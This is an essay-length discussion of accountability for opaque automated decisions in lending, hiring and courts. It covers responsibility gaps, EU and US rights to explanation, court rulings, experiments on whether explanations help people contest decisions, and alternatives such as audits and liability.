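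A language model's explanation gives good reason to accept its answer when the reader can check the argument, as with the carrying method or a computer-checked proof, but less when the reader lacks the knowledge or time to do so. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, which can make errors harder to notice. They suggest having experts and lay people judge explanations separately, since a doctor may spot flawed reasoning that impresses a patient.

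They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat explanations as arguments. Whether acting on one is safe depends on the action. A doctor who has verified the evidence for a diagnosis can act on it even if the model reached the diagnosis in another way. A hospital that wants to know whether the model will handle the next patient well, or whether the patient's sex influenced the diagnosis, needs to know how the model actually reached it. A sound argument that the model didn't use could mislead the hospital.

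People can sometimes test a language model's explanation of its own decision as they would a counterfactual explanation, by changing the factor it cites, such as a loan applicant's income, and running the model again. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model's answer can vary from one run to the next, or change when someone removes a comma. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison many times and also try trivial changes in wording. If the decision changes much more often with income than with punctuation, income probably affects it, but the test doesn't show what else does.

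## What accountability requires when a system cannot explain itself

A bank that rejects a loan application may owe the applicant three things. Someone should answer for the decision, which can mean defending it, correcting it or compensating her for the harm. The applicant may be entitled to reasons. She may also be entitled to contest the decision and have it reviewed by a person with the power to change it.

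Accountability can require an institution to compensate people for mistakes, give reasons for its decisions, and let people challenge them. An institution can do any one of these without the others, though people often treat them as a single demand for explanation. An airline can compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake without knowing why the chatbot made it. A bank can give a clear reason for a decision and then refuse to discuss it. An applicant can get a decision reversed by showing that the bank has the wrong income on file, even if nobody can explain how the model used that figure.

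### Who answers for the outcome

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People usually hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person could predict and control its behaviour. A learning machine follows rules that no programmer wrote, and its behaviour may change with experience. Matthias thought that if neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control what it does, it is unjust to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

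KataGo's developer could hardly have foreseen the cyclic attack, but a company may know that its system will make mistakes even if it can't predict which ones. A bank whose model is right 95% of the time should expect about 500 wrong decisions in every 10,000. By choosing to use the model, the bank accepts those errors, and it can set aside money and staff to correct them. That choice is enough reason to hold the bank accountable for the results.

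*Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal took a similar view. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the airline responsible.

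Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, has argued the opposite, saying that its software only evaluates qualifications and that the employer decides. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software, and every one rejected him. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco let his case proceed on claims that Workday's tools broke California civil-rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly by using signs of disability such as gaps in work history. The same judge had earlier accepted that a vendor can share liability when an employer hands over part of its hiring to the vendor's tools. Both rulings make it harder for a vendor to avoid answering for its software by saying that the employer decides, though neither establishes that the software discriminated.

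According to Montgomery, institutions choose between these two defences to suit the occasion, sometimes attributing the decision to the system and sometimes to a human reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that other people designed into the system.

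Putting a person "in the loop" can therefore make accountability worse. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of rejections a day, and sees the recommendations but not the reasons for them, has little chance of catching a mistake, yet the company's records will show that a person made each decision. A 2010 review in *Human Factors* found that people, including experts, tend to defer to automated outputs and examine them less closely than their own judgements.

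A case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA is a good test of whether opacity or institutions create the gap. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from the agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

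If the judges had accepted that SCHUFA, the credit agency, hadn't made the decision, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation that they could give. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) points out that the agency would have had no duty to explain, and that the lender generally doesn't have the information. This gap came from trade secrecy and from the way the two companies had divided the work, so it didn't depend on deep learning and would have existed even if SCHUFA's formula had been very simple.

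Other evidence also suggests that institutions matter. Rystrøm and colleagues note that even hand-coded systems with traceable rules diffuse accountability, because they move discretion from individual officials into software. In the Netherlands, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families claiming childcare benefits. Officials relied on the results without looking further, though they could have refused to act on a result that nobody could defend.

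Opacity itself leaves a smaller gap in accountability. If a company tested its system carefully and the system then fails in a way nobody could have expected, perhaps no one deserves blame. Courts can still make the company pay, because compensation doesn't always require blame. Opacity also helps institutions avoid responsibility. When nobody can trace how a hiring system reached a bad rejection, it is hard to prove whether the vendor's training or the employer's settings caused it.

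### What European law entitles people to know

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then contest the decision, give her own view and ask for a human to intervene. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

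In a case brought by a loan applicant known as OQ, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling placed the duty to explain on the company that produces the score, which has the necessary information.

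The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a second case, in which the judges had to decide how much a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The company also said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. A plausible description of the scoring method was no use to her if it implied the opposite of the actual result.

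The judges ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. It may be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result.

This standard requires an explanation to be faithful and easy to understand. That is hard for a large network, but the judges said that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. A counterfactual can meet both requirements, though readers may learn little from it about the model's other decisions.

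The customer must also be able to check whether the company is telling the truth. An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed giving her the scores of other people whom the company had assessed with the same method in the six months before and after her assessment. That would have exposed other people's data and perhaps trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a company which objects on such grounds must give the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny her access whenever a trade secret is involved. An expert can therefore check a secret formula without publishing it, but this doesn't solve the problem of a formula that no expert can interpret.

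Consumer lending now has a rule of its own. Under the European Union's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), national laws on consumer credit had to apply its requirements from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. The European Union directive gives the consumer the right to:

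- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- express her own point of view;
- ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant about the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to assess applicants. But the European Union's directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, so it doesn't cover the largest loan most people ever request.

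The EU's AI Act adds a broader right in Article 86. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for hiring, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, therefore argues that Article 18(8) governs credit scoring instead. This argument is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but less so for the mortgages that the directive excludes.

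| Law | When it applies | What a person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The decision is fully automated, or a lender relies heavily on an automated score | The procedure and principles actually applied, and human intervention |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing plays any part in assessing a covered loan | An explanation of the assessment, and a review by the lender |
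| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 16 June, Montgomery reports, the European Parliament voted to postpone the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to December 2027. Article 86 covers the same category of systems, so it is uncertain how much people can use it before then.

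None of these texts specifies exactly what an explanation must contain. Before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the weight of each factor across all cases, while a senior adviser to the Court of Justice wanted both those weights and the reasons for the individual result. The difference matters to applicants because income may have the largest weight overall even when a missed payment decides a particular case.

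### The American duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation have required American lenders to either give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't simply say that her score was too low. It must name factors that it actually considered, but it needn't explain how or why they counted against her. For example, it can cite "length of employment" without telling her how much longer she would have to stay in her job.

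In 2022 and 2023 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published two circulars about lenders that use complex algorithms. The bureau said that these lenders must still give specific reasons, and that they couldn't pick the nearest item from a sample form if it wasn't the true reason. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the statute and regulation they interpreted remain in force.

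The duty is hard to meet with an opaque model, because the lender has to work out which factors mattered most, and explanation methods can disagree about that. Even a readable model leaves some choice. Suppose a lender adds up points for income and credit history:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 30 |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | 40 | 50 |
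| Average for all applicants | 20 | 50 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant falls 30 points short on income and 20 on credit history, so income is the principal reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls 10 points short on income and 20 on credit history, so the principal reason is credit history. The official commentary on the regulation allows either comparison, but with a readable model, a regulator can see which one the lender chose and check the subtraction.

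### Whether explanations help or only reassure

Most of these laws assume that an explanation will help a person decide whether to challenge a decision. An experiment by researchers in Dublin suggests a less welcome effect. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes how the researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales:

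| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to participants' feeling that the court had treated them with respect. Feeling respected is a real benefit. According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, letting people contest a decision can correct errors, and it also respects their dignity even when there is no error to correct.

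But the fall in appeals is good news only if the people who stop appealing would have lost. The reported results don't separate correct rulings from incorrect ones, so we can't tell whether explanations discouraged hopeless appeals or justified ones. If both fall equally, explanations make a court look more legitimate while leaving more of its errors uncorrected. A better experiment would give some participants a mistaken ruling and measure whether an explanation made them more likely to appeal that ruling. Participants also only imagined the case, and people who have really lost money or custody of a child may be harder to reassure.

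Explanations may not always help people catch a system's errors. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported the same year that people who could see the workings of a simple model for predicting apartment prices were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. The clinicians described earlier also failed to notice that a system was biased despite its explanations, although LIME did help people spot obvious bad clues such as snow.

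Evidence from real cases is scarcer still. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the UK justice system and found many that measured efficiency and task performance, but none that examined the effects on people whose cases were sorted, advised on or decided with the help of AI.

### Justification in place of explanation

Górski thinks technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. Developers designed methods such as LIME and SHAP to help improve their models. When researchers showed lawyers texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced a classification, the lawyers didn't know what to make of them. They were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Górski calls the usual practice a "regulatory fiction", because a bank can comply on paper without giving the applicant anything she can use.

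Górski argues that a bank which relies on a credit score to refuse an applicant should justify its decision as a judge would. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or bias, but is expected to give the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that leads from them to the verdict. Judges don't have to describe what happened in their brains. When they rely on an expert, however, they can't just write that the expert decided. The bank should likewise set out the applicant's circumstances, the legal and contractual rules that apply and the reasoning that connects them to the refusal.

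An applicant can argue with such a document much more easily than with a list of weights. She can reply that the bank has misread her contract or counted a debt she has repaid. But a model might reject her because of where she lives, while the bank sends her a plausible letter about her savings. Górski suggests that language models could draft these letters, supported by a layer of expert rules. That makes the danger worse, because a language model could write a fluent letter to justify almost any refusal.

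The proposal works better if the bank must stand by the reasons in its letter, like the recruiter in Peters's example. Suppose the bank cites high debts, and the applicant shows that it has approved people with higher debts and otherwise similar finances. The bank should then have to find a better reason or grant the loan, whatever the model's score. Enforcing this requires someone who can compare the bank's letters with its decisions, because an applicant doesn't see how the bank treated others.

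Even then, a justification alone wouldn't satisfy the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which requires the company to explain the procedure it actually applied. Górski reads the right to explanation broadly, to include both a technical account and a legal justification. Providing both is safer than providing either alone, because the applicant gets an argument she can answer and the regulator gets the information needed to detect a false one.

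### What a person needs to contest a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove that the decision was wrong.

Recourse means advice on how to get a better decision next time, such as "You would have got an interview with one more internship." That advice doesn't help an applicant who thinks the employer has already treated her unlawfully. She needs to know whether the result would have changed with her race, sex or age, which recourse leaves out because she can't change them. The employer also has a reason to withhold that information. Many different changes could each have reversed the same decision, and an employer that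 chooses which one to disclose can choose one that doesn't suggest discrimination.

Three of their examples show how much depends on the kind of error:

- Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned away from low-skill service jobs after personality tests. The useful counterfactual is that he would have got an interview with a better test result. It supports a complaint only together with evidence that his illness affected the result and didn't affect his work.
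- Yaojun, an imaginary vegan, learns that a hospital's model would not have predicted chronic fatigue if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case leaves him with too much iron. He can contest the prediction only if he knows enough medicine to see that the pattern doesn't apply to him.
- Aisha, also imaginary, can't get a mortgage because the bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. It is much simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

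Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if her record described a white woman or a Black man, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Changing one feature at a time would miss this. If the employer may not use n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them to change, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

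Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask about his test result and then about his race, instead of accepting whichever answer the company preferred. Without a limit, someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A case worker with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge would help people choose their questions, much as a doctor asks about habits a patient hadn't thought to mention.

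The case worker is probably the more important half of this proposal, since Yaojun lacked knowledge rather than answers. It is also the expensive half, and Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is reasonable. They consider only fully automated decisions. When an official makes the final choice, the applicant also needs to find out how that official used the model's recommendation.

Testing a model with different inputs can't reveal every kind of discrimination. If a hiring model has no input for disability, Mobley can't test the effect of changing it. He could remove a gap from his work history and see the result improve, but he would still have to show that such gaps are more common among disabled applicants. That requires data about many people, which an individual rarely has.

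### Testing, audits and liability as substitutes

Some critics of the right to explanation would rely on independent testing instead, as regulators do for medicines. Testing can show that a system is accurate enough to use, and it protects people who would never file a complaint. But it doesn't help the 5% of people whom a 95% accurate model gets wrong. Huang and Grote object that relying on testing takes away people's power to act on their own behalf. Rejected applicants can't opt out of the decision the way patients can usually refuse a drug that doesn't suit them.

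Audits can find problems that no explanation of a single decision would reveal. One American program selected patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. An accurate explanation of any single decision would have cited low expected costs and sounded reasonable. Researchers discovered the bias by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score. A few American states and cities now require bias audits or notices for automated hiring, but an audit doesn't reopen anyone's case unless the law requires it.

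Liability gives companies a reason to look for problems and compensates people harmed by their systems. The main difficulty is proof, because a claimant who can't see inside a system may be unable to show that it was defective or that the defect caused her injury. The EU's new rules on defective products, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company that chose to sell the opaque system must then rebut that presumption. But the rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they help a patient harmed by a diagnostic program but not an applicant refused by a lender.

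These methods can replace some explanations, but not the reasons that an individual is legally owed. A lender that uses an opaque model has to extract the true reasons from it afterwards, and may fail. For credit decisions, it is usually easier to start with a model whose reasons the lender can read, and such models often predict about as well.

Contesting a decision also requires a reviewer who can reverse it. According to Montgomery, a company's records show that a reviewer approved a rejection, but not whether the reviewer could realistically have done anything else. Institutions could measure this by slipping cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. If reviewers miss nearly all of the errors, applicants have a formal right of appeal but little chance of getting a wrong decision reversed.
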